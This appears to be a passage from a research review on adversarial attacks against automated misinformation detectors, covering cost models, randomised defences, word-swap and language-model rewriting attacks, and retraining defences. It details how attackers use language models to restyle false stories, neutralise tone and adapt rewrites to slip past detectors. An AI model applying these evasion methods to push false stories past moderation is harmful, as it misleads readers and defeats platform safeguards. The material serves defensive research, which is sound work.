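For costs like these, the best response is to raise the requirement by the most that people would add to cheat. Suppose that students from homes with at least 100 books do well, and that any family would buy up to 50 books to secure a place. A published requirement of 100 books would admit families that started with as few as 50, while a requirement of 150 would admit only those that started with at least 100. The higher requirement would make the selection accurate again, but many qualified families would have to buy books they didn't need.

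Setting a stricter requirement works only if cheating takes money or effort and whoever sets the requirement knows roughly how much. If a school required families to own a certain number of books, and books were free, every family could meet the requirement, however high it was. A misinformation detector that required three references instead of one would have the same problem, since an attacker can invent three almost as easily as one.

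Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They set the cost of adding words or capital letters at a tenth of the cost of removing links or phone numbers, which spammers need to make money. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers made only small changes. But the spammers' changes were simulated, and Hardt and colleagues call the exact cost values rather arbitrary.

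### Gaming a test and really improving

In the model by Hardt and colleagues, the right decision depends on what a person was like before any changes, so every change counts as gaming. But some changes can also make a person more qualified, since a student whose parents buy books to raise the student's score might read them and learn. Later work, such as *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), gives each person a hidden true qualification and distinguishes raising the score from raising the qualification.

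A similar distinction applies to news. A publisher who adds an invented reference is gaming the detector, while one who looks for a real source, finds that the story is wrong and corrects it has improved. Ideally, publishing the truth would be the easiest way past a detector. A site that only wants advertising money might then do so, if true stories attract nearly as many clicks as invented ones. A propagandist probably wouldn't, because correcting the article's central claim would remove its whole benefit to them.

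### Why a defender might choose at random

Attackers can evade a fixed limit by staying just below it. If a platform reviews every post likely to reach more than 10,000 people, an attacker will aim for 9,999. If the platform lowers the limit to 5,000, the attacker will aim for 4,999, and reviewers will spend their time on honest posts.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, found that the defender's best strategy in such a game is to choose at random among several thresholds, based on how much the attacker would gain rather than on how suspicious an item looks. The attacker's best reply is to imitate only the kinds of normal behaviour that bring the highest gains. In their model, the attacker keeps the gain from an attack even if the defender detects it. This assumption fits misinformation, because thousands of people may read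 a post before a platform removes it.

Randomising between two detectors can also make disguise unprofitable. Suppose the detectors rely on different cues, fooling either one costs 0.6, and getting an article through is worth 1. An attacker who knows which detector the platform uses makes a profit of 0.4. If the platform instead picks a detector by coin toss for each article, an attacker who fools only one gets through half the time and loses 0.1 on average. Fooling both costs 1.2, for a loss of 0.2, so the attacker does better by giving up.

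The platform could get the same protection by running both detectors and flagging anything either one flags. But if each detector wrongly flagged a different 5% of honest articles, running both would flag 10% of them, while choosing one detector by coin toss would still flag 5%.

In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) tested the idea on data about card fraud, credit and house prices. Choosing at random between two classifiers raised accuracy by up to 13, 8 and 15 percentage points respectively over the best single classifier. The gains appeared only when cheating was neither very easy nor very hard. Once cheating was easy enough for everyone, both approaches fell to 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. In the coin-toss example, if fooling each detector reduced the attacker's gain by 0.1 instead of 0.6, the attacker would fool both and keep 0.8.

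Keeping a single detector secret is a weaker alternative. In Geary and Gouk's simulation with the card-fraud data, secrecy helped at first, but the advantage was gone by the time people had shared 100 of the classifier's decisions. Under certain assumptions about how people guess a classifier's rules, *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) found that secrecy can make the classifier considerably less accurate.

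Randomising can give two identical articles different verdicts, which is hard to justify to the author of the flagged one. An attacker can also post the same story several times, and if each copy gets a new random draw, one will probably pass.

### Consequences of falsity and habits of liars

How hard a cue is to remove depends largely on why it occurs in false texts. Some cues exist because the claim is false. For example, if a text falsely claims that officials admitted tap water causes memory loss, no transcript of the admission exists, and other records may contradict it. The attacker can only remove such a cue by changing the claim or tampering with the record.

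Other cues are habits of people who spread falsehoods, such as writing in capital letters, insulting people or leaving out quotations. A false claim doesn't require any of these, so a careful liar can avoid them all. Honest but excitable writers may also have all of these habits.

Some cues can belong to either group, depending on how a detector measures them. Counting references measures a habit, which an attacker can change by inventing a few, but checking whether each reference supports the claim measures something much closer to a consequence of falsity. In the worked example, this check would raise the cost of fixing "missing sources" well above 0.3.

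A cue can also be hard to change even though it doesn't result from an article being false. An outlet needs years to build a reputation, so judging articles by their source may deter attackers who start new sites. But an honest new outlet has no reputation either, and an established one can publish a false story.

Even a cue that exists because a claim is false helps only if the detector can observe it. For example, there may be no record to contradict a false claim about a private conversation. An attacker who can choose what to claim can pick one like this and avoid the cost of 5.

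### Where the assumptions break down

Most of these models assume that the defender knows the attacker's costs and gains. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) call this unrealistic in security and replace the fixed values with probabilities. The defender simulates many possible attackers with different costs and gains, and counts how often they choose each disguise. The defence then depends less on a single guess, although somebody still has to estimate the range of costs.

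The models also fix the attacker's goal as getting a particular item accepted. Someone running a propaganda campaign might be just as happy to spread a different claim, or to submit so many doubtful stories that fact-checkers can't keep up. A calculation that treats each article separately doesn't account for either aim.

A third assumption is that every item has a correct label that doesn't change. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a defender who updates the classifier each round and learns the true label after each decision. With news, the truth may take months to emerge, and early reports that seemed wrong sometimes turn out to be right. An article can also mislead by selecting true facts, and people may then disagree about its label even when they have all the evidence.

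Language models lower the cost of removing style cues. Suppose they cut it by 90%, to 0.01 and 0.03. This makes little difference to an attacker who gains 1 from each article, since disguise was already worthwhile at 0.1. It matters more for a minor post that brings in only 0.05, which used to cost more to disguise than it was worth but is now profitable to disguise. Cheap rewriting may therefore have its greatest effect on large volumes of low-value content, which attackers previously had no reason to disguise.

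Language models also undermine the assumption that each additional change takes an adversary more effort. In the game by Dalvi and colleagues, a spammer's effort grows with every word that has to be changed. A language model can change an article's tone, vocabulary and layout in one pass, so a detector with fifty style cues may be only slightly harder to fool than one with five.

Rewriting a false claim does not alter the public record, so a cue that comes from checking the claim against that record is still hard to remove. It could become easier to remove if text generators made it easy to publish false supporting documents and the detector retrieved them as evidence.

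## Can rewriting alone carry a false story past a detector?

Cost models predict that attackers will remove style cues whenever doing so takes few resources. Researchers have tested how well this works by attacking real detectors, using methods that range from changing single letters to having a language model rewrite whole articles. Most of the detectors were built on models released between 2018 and 2024.

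### Changing single words and letters

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, built a benchmark called BODEGA to measure how well small edits work. It has four tasks:

- **Hyperpartisan news:** whole articles, with labels based on the publisher
- **Propaganda:** single sentences, some of which use a manipulation technique such as name-calling
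- **Fact-checking:** a claim together with a Wikipedia passage that supports or refutes it
- **Rumours:** Twitter threads, with labels based on how reliable the first post's source was

They trained four detectors for each task, from a small neural network to Gemma 7B, an open Google model from 2024. They then ran eight attack programs on about 400 texts per task. Most of these programs change one word or letter at a time, check how the detector's score changes, and continue until the detector's classification changes. For example, BERT-ATTACK replaces words with others that BERT rates as likely in the same place, and DeepWordBug alters letters within words.

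The table gives averages over the four detectors. The meaning score is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how close the edited text is to the original.

| Task | Program | Verdicts flipped | Meaning score | Tests per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | BERT-ATTACK | 90% | 0.63 | 910 |
| Hyperpartisan news | DeepWordBug | 33% | 0.78 | 391 |
| Propaganda | BERT-ATTACK | 72% | 0.69 | 76 |
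| Propaganda | DeepWordBug | 26% | 0.79 | 27 |
| Fact-checking | BERT-ATTACK | 83% | 0.72 | 153 |
| Fact-checking | DeepWordBug | 31% | 0.83 | 54 |

Rumour threads were the hardest to disguise, perhaps because a thread contains many posts and each gives some indication of its credibility. Larger detectors were often easier to fool. Attacks on the Gemma models were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT.

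In one successful attack, the program changed "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left" at the start of a sentence about the Trump administration. The detector had classified the original sentence as propaganda with 95% confidence, but it classified the edited one as not propaganda with 55% confidence. The new classification was wrong because the insult is still there. However, the edited sentence makes less sense. The program needed 26 attempts to find this edit.

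These success rates count every flipped verdict, including honest texts that a detector began to flag and texts that it had misjudged to begin with, so they are not quite rates of evasion. Only the fact-checking labels concern the truth of a claim. A program can also achieve a high rate while ruining the text. SCPN, a program that paraphrases everything without using the detector's score, flipped 82% of verdicts on news articles, but its meaning score was 0.09.

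### Whether the meaning survived

A 2024 competition at CheckThat!, a series of shared research tasks on misinformation, had people check the edited texts. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how six teams attacked detectors on BODEGA's four tasks and a fifth about COVID-19 tweets. One detector was a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, given extra training on edited texts.

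For the fact-checking task, annotators took 100 of each team's edits that had flipped this detector's verdict and compared them with the originals. The last column below is the share of verdicts flipped times the share of edits that kept the meaning, a rough estimate of how often an attack did both.

| Team | Main method | Verdicts flipped | Automatic meaning score | Meaning kept, according to people | Both |
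|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters, some new words | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters, split words | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | New words | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | New words | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | New words | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |

OpenFact won the competition on the automatic measures, but its edits often changed a key fact such as a time or place. TextTrojaners had the second-highest automatic score in the table for preserving meaning, but the lowest human rating. BODEGA uses the same automatic score, so its success rates for word replacement probably overstate how often a false claim got past the detector with its meaning unchanged.

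Small edits are most likely to change the meaning in fact-checking, where changing 1990 to 1991 produces a different claim. Changing a word in a long article would usually matter less. The annotators also agreed only moderately with each other. The texts included the Wikipedia passage as well as the claim, but a real attacker could not normally edit the evidence.

Replacing letters with look-alikes, such as "l" with "1", preserved the meaning best. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that such changes can escape readers' notice, but the annotators saw the differences highlighted and judged only the meaning, so their judgments don't show whether readers would notice. A platform can also convert many look-alike characters back before running its detector.

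### Learning a detector's weaknesses

The programs described so far start afresh with every text, but an organisation that posts propaganda every day could learn from its earlier successes and failures. To imitate this, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) developed XARELLO, presented in *Know Thine Enemy*. The program learns by trial and error which word replacements work against a particular detector. It trains on up to 3,200 texts and receives a reward whenever an edit moves the detector's score towards the opposite verdict. It then attacks about 400 new texts per task.

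Against detectors based on BERT, it compared with BERT-ATTACK as follows:

| Task | BERT-ATTACK, verdicts flipped | Tests per text | XARELLO, verdicts flipped | Tests per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 77.0% | 147 | 99.5% | 7 |
| Propaganda | 69.7% | 80 | 96.2% | 30 |
| Rumours | 43.9% | 774 | 43.6% | 632 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 96.5% | 648 | 58.3% | 564 |

Practice helped XARELLO most on fact-checking, where an unpractised version needed 74 tests per text. It helped much less with long texts, because XARELLO could make at most five changes in each practice attempt, which was rarely enough to reverse the detector's verdict on an article.

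The figure of seven tests excludes those XARELLO ran during practice. For the fact-checking task, it went through 3,200 texts 20 times, with five attempts at each text and up to five edits per attempt, for a total of between 320,000 and 1.6 million tests. Only an attacker with a copy of the detector could realistically practice on this scale.

A close look at 67 of the altered propaganda sentences shows that XARELLO often changed parts of words, for instance turning "hypocritically" into "hypoclipically", which a hurried reader might miss. It also replaced emotional words with bland ones, such as "injustice" with "work". About half of these replacements made the sentence ungrammatical. Even a grammatical sentence may no longer be propaganda without its loaded word, in which case the detector would be right to accept it.

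### Rephrasing with few attempts

Hundreds of tests per text are unrealistic on a social network, where estimates of the posting limit range from 10 to 100 a day. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion therefore allowed only 50 tests per text in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024). Their program, TREPAT, has a small language model rephrase a text piece by piece. The simple version submits these rephrasings as they are, while the full version breaks them into small changes, such as "rise of" to "surge in", and combines those that move the detector's score furthest.

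The table shows the share of verdicts that each method flipped on BERT detectors, with TREPAT's meaning scores in brackets.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, small changes | TREPAT, whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 35% | 39% (0.71) | 56% (0.54) |
| Fact-checking | 31% | 44% (0.82) | 64% (0.73) |
| Rumours | 5% | 14% (0.87) | 17% (0.69) |
| Hyperpartisan news | 0% | 19% (0.94) | 30% (0.90) |

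BERT-ATTACK, so successful against hyperpartisan news detectors when it could run hundreds of tests, failed on every article once its attempts were limited. It begins by checking how much each word matters to the verdict, and the articles averaged about 700 words. A limit on attempts is thus a good defence against word-by-word searches, but it is less effective against a language model, which can change many words in one attempt.

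Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best rival method in 350 cases. When they had a preference, they judged TREPAT's version better at preserving meaning in 64–75% of cases, depending on the task. They judged its language more natural in 40–59%, with the lowest share in fact-checking. Because the linguists only compared the two texts, these results don't establish how often the original claim survived rewriting.

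Rephrasing worked slightly better when it moved a text away from its usual style. An informal tone worked best for news articles and encyclopaedia-based claims, and a formal one for tweets. This may mean that an unfamiliar style confuses a detector whether or not it sounds more trustworthy.

TREPAT also has an advantage that most attackers lack, because it receives the detector's exact score, such as 27% credible, and not just the verdict. Przybyła and colleagues designed it this way so that companies could test their own detectors with it but attackers could not easily use it against them. Lowd and Meek's spammers, who saw only verdicts, typically needed thousands of test messages.

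### Rewriting whole articles in another outlet's style

Restyling, or rewriting a text in another style or tone while keeping its factual claims, doesn't require access to the detector. For the test mentioned earlier, Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the false articles in the style of CNN and the honest ones in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid, using the same short instruction each time.

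The three test sets were 90 political articles from PolitiFact, 1,584 celebrity stories from GossipCop, and 1,500 articles from LUN, which includes satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The table shows how many F1 points the 13 detectors lost.

| Test set | Ten detectors trained for the task | Three general language models |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 9–15 | 21–30 |
| GossipCop | 3–6 | 9–28 |
| LUN | 13–32 | 11–38 |

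The often-quoted loss of 38 points is for Llama 2 13B, a 2023 chat model that was not trained for the task. Detectors that were trained for it held up well on celebrity gossip, possibly because true and false gossip already sound alike, so the detectors had relied less on style. They did worst on LUN, where Wu and colleagues believe the distinctive styles of satire, hoaxes and propaganda had encouraged detectors to rely on wording.

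These losses mix missed falsehoods with false alarms, because GPT-3.5 rewrote the honest articles too. A propagandist can restyle false stories but has no way to make Reuters publish in a tabloid's style. Suppose a detector judges 90 of 100 false articles and 90 of 100 honest ones correctly, for an average F1 of 90. After restyling, it catches only 70 false articles and accepts only 50 honest ones, and F1 drops to 60. If the attacker had restyled only the false articles, F1 would have been 80, so evasion would account for ten of the 30 lost points.

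Wu and colleagues don't report the two kinds of error separately, but another of their tests gives an idea of their relative size. They repeated the experiment with the honest articles in the style of The Sun, a British tabloid, and the false ones still in the style of CNN. These are the F1 scores on LUN:

| Detector | Original articles | Honest articles as National Enquirer | Honest articles as The Sun |
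|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.0 | 56.4 | 68.5 |
| RoBERTa | 82.1 | 52.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.0 | 32.6 | 50.8 |

Changing the tabloid recovered 6 to 18 points, about half of the loss for three of these detectors. The false articles had the same disguise in both tests, so that part of the loss must have come from false alarms. Disguising the false articles as New York Times stories instead of CNN stories changed the scores by less than two points.

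*Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (2025) reports a more one-sided test, using articles from "pink slime" sites, which pose as local newspapers but publish cheap, mass-produced articles. Language models rewrote only the pink slime articles, to make them read like better journalism. The F1 of a BERT detector fell from 89 to 48 when GPT-4o-mini did the rewriting, and to 50 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Rewriting one side can therefore be enough to defeat a detector. However, this detector was meant to recognise a type of outlet, and pink slime articles need not be false.

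### Changing only the emotional tone

Changing an article's tone may be enough to fool a detector, without imitating a particular outlet. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) told a language model to change the emotional tone of articles but leave the facts alone. They first made false articles more positive and true ones more negative, because earlier research had associated fake news with negative language. The F1 of a RoBERTa detector fell from 81.3 to 59.8 on PolitiFact and from 74.1 to 58.0 on GossipCop. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024 with no training for the task, lost only about five points on PolitiFact and four on GossipCop, but it started from lower scores.

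This test also altered both honest and false articles. A second one, which used only Llama 3.1 8B, makes it possible to count the two kinds of error separately:

| Tone of the articles | PolitiFact: false articles caught, of 45 | PolitiFact: honest articles flagged, of 45 | GossipCop: false articles caught, of 792 | GossipCop: honest articles flagged, of 792 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 | 0 | 267 | 159 |
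| Positive | 25 | 12 | 438 | 401 |
| Negative | 30 | 13 | 505 | 431 |
| Neutral | 16 | 5 | 201 | 162 |

Neutral wording was the most effective at hiding false articles, reducing the share caught from 49% to 36% on PolitiFact and from 34% to 25% on GossipCop. Both positive and negative wording made the model more likely to label articles as fake, whether they were false or honest. The model seems to have treated emotion in general as a sign of fake news.

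Neutral wording had a modest effect, and the original detector was already missing more than half of the false articles. On PolitiFact, the difference was six articles in a single run. Neutral wording also did not hide false articles from every detector. On GossipCop, DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, was trained for the task and caught 87% of the neutrally worded false stories, though it also flagged 45% of the neutrally worded honest ones.

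A misinformation expert compared 30 rewritten articles, ten for each tone, with their originals to check whether the facts had changed. The expert found no factual changes in the neutral versions. The negative versions kept the facts least often, at 70%, mostly because the language model had altered quotations to make them sound negative. Ten articles are too few to be sure that neutral rewriting preserves facts. Even if it changed a fact in one article out of four, a sample of ten would contain no changes about 6% of the time.

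### Tests on newer models

*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, November 2026) tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on the restyled articles from Wu and colleagues. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and had no special training for the task. They were 59–89% accurate on the original articles but 31–41% accurate on the most damaging restyled set, which is worse than guessing. They remained about 95% confident, so a platform that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would miss many of these errors.

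Singh and colleagues also tested rewrites in each of four tones. Sensational and emotional versions reduced accuracy to 58–83% of its original level. Objective and neutral versions barely reduced it, and on GossipCop they raised it slightly. This fits the evidence that much of the loss comes from true articles rewritten to sound like tabloid stories.

Singh and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the finding by Tahmasebi and colleagues that neutral wording was best at hiding false stories from detectors. The two results may be compatible, because a detector can miss more false articles and keep the same average accuracy if it also flags fewer honest ones. Singh and colleagues did not break down their results by type of article. The rewrites also came from different experiments, and GPT-3.5 alone produced those in the November test.

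The larger models in Lai's test, such as GPT-5.2, may rely less on wording than small models do, since a hard-news style had little effect on their verdicts. But Lai restyled only genuine articles, so the result doesn't show whether these models would detect a false story in the same style.

### Fixed rewrites and adaptive attackers

Restyling and changes of tone are fixed rewrites, applied to every article regardless of the detector's response. An adaptive attacker would keep only the changes that help. With Llama 3.1 8B as the detector, neutral wording got 10 of the 22 detected PolitiFact articles past the model, but it also led the model to flag 4 articles it had originally missed. An attacker who tested each original first and rewrote only those the model flagged would avoid those 4 losses.

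| | PolitiFact: false articles caught | GossipCop: false articles caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 49% | 34% |
| Every article made neutral | 36% | 25% |
| Only flagged articles made neutral | 27% | 18% |

Testing each article once increases the benefit of neutral rewriting by about 70% on PolitiFact and 90% on GossipCop. An attacker who could try several rewrites of each flagged article would probably do better still. Results from fixed rewrites can therefore underestimate an adaptive attacker's success, even where false alarms on restyled honest articles make the detector's overall drop in performance look too large.

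The experiments with adaptive attackers have different limits. XARELLO and most of the CheckThat! teams replaced individual words or letters, which often damaged the claim or the grammar. TREPAT combined a language model's rephrasing with responses from the detector, but used small language models and relied on the detector's exact scores.

The two approaches also differ in how well their rewrites work against a new detector. Przybyła and colleagues expect XARELLO's edits to work only on the model they were found for, so an attacker would have to start again if a platform replaced its detector. Restyling lowered the scores of all 13 detectors that Wu and colleagues tested, although GPT-3.5 had not tailored its rewrites to any of them. Replacing one detector with another that relies on the same style cues would offer little protection against restyling.

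## Does retraining on disguised falsehoods restore the defence?

If restyled articles fool a detector, its developers can add restyled articles to its training data. Training a model on examples altered to fool it is called adversarial training. Lowd and Meek's spam filters recovered almost completely after retraining on padded spam, but the spammer in that test kept using the same words. How much retraining helps a misinformation detector depends on how well it works against disguises the developers did not think of, and on how soon they can get labelled examples of new ones.

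### Training on restyled copies

Wu and colleagues followed their attack with a defence called SheepDog, a RoBERTa detector that learns from several versions of the same article. The training works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 rewrites each labelled article in two tones typical of reliable outlets (objective and neutral) and two typical of unreliable ones (sensational and emotionally triggering). The detector trains on the original and one randomly chosen copy of each type.
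2. GPT-3.5 also reads each false article and picks the reasons for distrusting it from a fixed list, such as a lack of credible sources. These reasons become extra labels. True articles get none.
3. The detector predicts a verdict and a set of reasons for all three versions, and training reduces the sum of three penalties:

L = L_news + L_style + L_attr

L_news penalises a wrong verdict on the original article, L_style penalises verdicts that change with the style, and L_attr penalises wrong reasons.

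L_style uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Suppose the detector rates the original 90% likely to be fake, the sensational copy 95% and the neutral copy 50%. The penalty for differing from the original is about 0.02 for the sensational copy and 0.37 for the neutral one, and L_style is their average, 0.19. Most of the penalty therefore comes from the neutral copy. L_style would be zero if the detector gave all three versions the same wrong verdict, so the training also needs L_news.

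The table compares SheepDog with an ordinary RoBERTa detector. In the restyled sets, true articles imitate the National Enquirer and false ones imitate CNN.

| F1 | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, original | SheepDog, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.4 | 76.2 | 88.4 | 81.0 |
| GossipCop | 74.1 | 71.0 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| LUN | 82.1 | 52.5 | 93.0 | 85.6 |

On GossipCop and LUN, SheepDog did better on restyled articles than RoBERTa did on unaltered ones. On PolitiFact, it recovered less than half of the 11 points that RoBERTa had lost. The training didn't make SheepDog worse on unaltered articles, and it helped a lot on LUN.

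Nearly all of the benefit came from the restyled copies. Without them, SheepDog's F1 on the restyled sets was at most one point higher than RoBERTa's. Removing only the extra labels for reasons lowered SheepDog's F1 by at most one point.

F1 on restyled LUN articles also depended on the style of the training copies. It was about 86 when the unreliable-style copies were all sensational and about 77 when they were all emotionally triggering. The sensational copies were presumably more like the attack, which imitated the National Enquirer. GPT-3.5 also wrote both the training copies and the test articles.

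### Searching for the most damaging rewrites

SheepDog's four tones never change, so a detector might learn to handle those four and little else. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, let the training look for its own rewrites. Their method, AdStyle, repeats four steps for ten rounds:

1. GPT-3.5 receives the rewriting instructions from earlier rounds, with a score for how much each one confused the detector, and proposes 30 new ones.
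2. The program applies each instruction to 30 training articles and measures the detector's AUROC on the results.
3. It selects three instructions that confuse the detector, preserve the meaning and differ from one another.
4. The detector trains on the original articles and on copies rewritten with the selected instructions.

The search soon moved on to cryptic and apocalyptic tones that few propagandists would use. Park and colleagues think these helped because they exposed the detector to sentence structures it had rarely encountered. Without the scores from earlier rounds, average AUROC under attack on PolitiFact was 88.3% instead of 94.0%. Choosing the three instructions at random lowered it by only one point.

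They then tested AdStyle on attacks it had not trained on. These are the AUROC figures for PolitiFact:

| Attack | Ordinary detector | SheepDog | AdStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 imitates four outlets (average) | 85.5% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemini Pro imitates the same outlets | 83.1% | 89.0% | 91.2% |
| A language model tries to evade detection | 88.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| A language model summarises the article | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.2% |
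| A language model copies the style of a real CNN article | 89.0% | 92.8% | 94.3% |
| A paraphrasing program trained to fool detectors | 83.1% | 90.0% | 92.1% |

AdStyle kept its lead throughout, although changing the rewriter from GPT-3.5 to Gemini Pro lowered its score by almost three points. Its advantage was largest when training data was scarce. With a tenth of the PolitiFact training set, its AUROC under attack was 78%, compared with 65% for SheepDog and 61% for the ordinary detector.

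The outlet attacks are milder than those by Wu and colleagues, because they rewrite the whole test set in one style at a time instead of giving true and false articles opposite disguises. The attackers also didn't use AdStyle's verdicts to revise their attacks. In the CheckThat! competition, attackers who could see the verdicts and retry flipped at least half of them, even though the detector had extra training on edited texts, but many of their edits changed the claim.

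### Removing the tone before judging

Tahmasebi and colleagues neutralise an article's tone instead of teaching a detector to ignore it. In their system, AdSent, a language model rewrites every training article in a neutral tone, and they train Llama 3.1 8B to classify the neutral versions. The system rewrites each new article the same way before classifying it, so an attacker's choice of tone should have little effect.

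Their main test used articles that a language model had already made neutral:

| Detector | PolitiFact, F1 | GossipCop, F1 | GossipCop, false articles caught | GossipCop, honest articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, ordinary training | 67.0 | 70.4 | 87% | 45% |
| SheepDog | 83.0 | 39.6 | 96% | 93% |
| AdSent | 87.8 | 78.3 | 72% | 11% |

The test favoured AdSent, which had trained on exactly this kind of neutral text. Even so, SheepDog did very badly on GossipCop, where it labelled almost everything fake. It caught 96% of the false stories, so a propagandist would have gained nothing from neutral wording here, but it also flagged 93% of the honest articles, so a platform could not use it.

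It is unclear why this happened, because SheepDog's training included neutral copies of true articles, labelled as true. A different language model may have left traces that SheepDog associated with fake news. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

AdSent also did better than SheepDog on the style attacks that SheepDog's designers had devised. Across the four restyled versions of PolitiFact, AdSent's F1 was 84–88 and SheepDog's was 80–82. The results for each type of article are more informative:

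| | False articles caught, original | False articles caught, disguised as CNN or New York Times | Honest articles flagged, original | Honest articles flagged, disguised as tabloid stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SheepDog | 88% | 78–85% | 9% | 18–20% |
| AdSent | 84% | 91–93% | 5% | 18–22% |

AdSent caught more false articles after the disguise than before, so its entire loss came from false alarms on honest articles that a language model had rewritten as tabloid stories. SheepDog missed somewhat more false articles after the disguise, but false alarms still accounted for more of its loss than missed articles did. Both did much better than language models without special training, which kept only 56–69% of their accuracy on the same attacks, according to Singh and colleagues. SheepDog kept about 90% of its accuracy on PolitiFact.

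The comparison between AdSent and SheepDog has two weaknesses. PolitiFact's test set has only 90 articles, so a lead of five points amounts to four or five articles. AdSent also uses a far larger model, so some of its advantage may be unrelated to tone.

### Disguises that the training did not include

Two studies from October 2026 tested these defences on new rewrites. Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, had GPT-4o rewrite true and false articles alike with one of four emotions. SheepDog's F1 scores varied widely:

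| Test set | Original | Joy | Anger | Sadness | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 88.7 | 75.7 | 84.2 | 79.6 | 70.2 |
| GossipCop | 75.9 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 76.0 | 74.5 |
| LUN | 92.6 | 85.9 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 87.4 |

Cheerful versions of political stories hurt SheepDog's performance most. It had been trained on sensational and emotionally triggering versions, which in political news are perhaps more often alarming than joyful. PolitiFact also provides only 360 training articles, compared with at least 6,000 in each of the other two collections.

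*MANTIS* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to create three new disguises, which changed an article's journalistic style, its emotion, or how it appeals to readers to share it. The disguises made honest articles more sensational and false ones more sober. For each detector, the researchers counted how many originally correct verdicts at least one disguise overturned. This is roughly what an attacker with three attempts could achieve, although the count includes honest articles.

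They also trained their own detector, again based on Llama 3.1 8B. Each training article has six ready-made rewrites. The program finds the one the detector currently gets most wrong, then trains the detector on that rewrite and the original.

| Detector | PolitiFact, verdicts overturned | GossipCop, verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| SheepDog | 16.5% | 8.6% |
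| AdSent | 8.6% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original articles only | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| MANTIS | 7.5% | 5.1% |

SheepDog's training hardly helped on PolitiFact but nearly halved the damage on GossipCop. AdSent, which trains against changes of tone, helped more on PolitiFact than on GossipCop, where it did worse than a Llama detector trained only on unaltered articles. Training against changes of tone may therefore not help against other disguises.

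The fourth row of the table also suggests that part of the defence's apparent success comes from using a larger model. With ordinary training, switching from RoBERTa to Llama reduced overturned verdicts from 17.1% to 11.8% on PolitiFact and from 15.7% to 9.1% on GossipCop. Adding the most damaging rewrites to the training data reduced them further, but by a smaller amount.

However, a larger or newer model that has not been trained for the task does not restore the defence. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from 2026, had an F1 of 80.4 on the original PolitiFact articles but 57–61 on the disguised ones.

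Even the most robust detector, MANTIS, did worse against an older attack. Its F1 fell from 93.5 to between 82 and 89 on the four sets of PolitiFact articles restyled by Wu and colleagues. AdSent scored higher than MANTIS on two of the sets and lower on the other two.

These studies do not settle whether SheepDog's failure on neutral GossipCop articles was a fluke. SheepDog did well on GossipCop in both, but neither tested it on honest articles in a neutral tone, the kind it had misjudged before. Guo and colleagues added emotion to every article, and the MANTIS researchers made only the false ones neutral.

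AdSent's rewriting step also takes a lot of processor time. In a test on 1,350 Chinese posts and their disguised versions, AdSent used 14 hours and MANTIS used ten minutes. Both had been trained on English celebrity news, and neither was more than 62% accurate on the Chinese posts.

### Generators and detectors that train against each other

AdStyle adjusts its rewriting instructions to the detector, but its only feedback is a score for each instruction. In other systems, the generator also receives an explanation of what led the detector to flag its articles, and the two take turns improving, much as spammers and filter developers did.

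In *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection*, Tian, Ho and Chen (2025) adapted both a fake news generator and a detector without retraining any model. Both sides are language models that follow written instructions, and only the instructions change. The detector has models debate whether an article is true, and another model acts as judge. The generator's side then analyses the transcript to identify what revealed the article as false, and revises its instructions. If the detector misses a false article, the debaters who argue that articles are fake receive a description of the generator's strategy.

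The generator gained far more than the detector. After one revision by the generator, GPT-4o mini's F1 for false articles fell from 67 to 19 on Weibo21, a Chinese collection, and from 45 to 14 on GossipCop, an English one. The F1 of a smaller detector trained for the task fell from 71 to 50 on Weibo21 and from 61 to 59 on GossipCop. The debating detector's own revision raised the share of revised false articles it caught from 17% to 22% on Weibo21 and from 45% to 53% on GossipCop.

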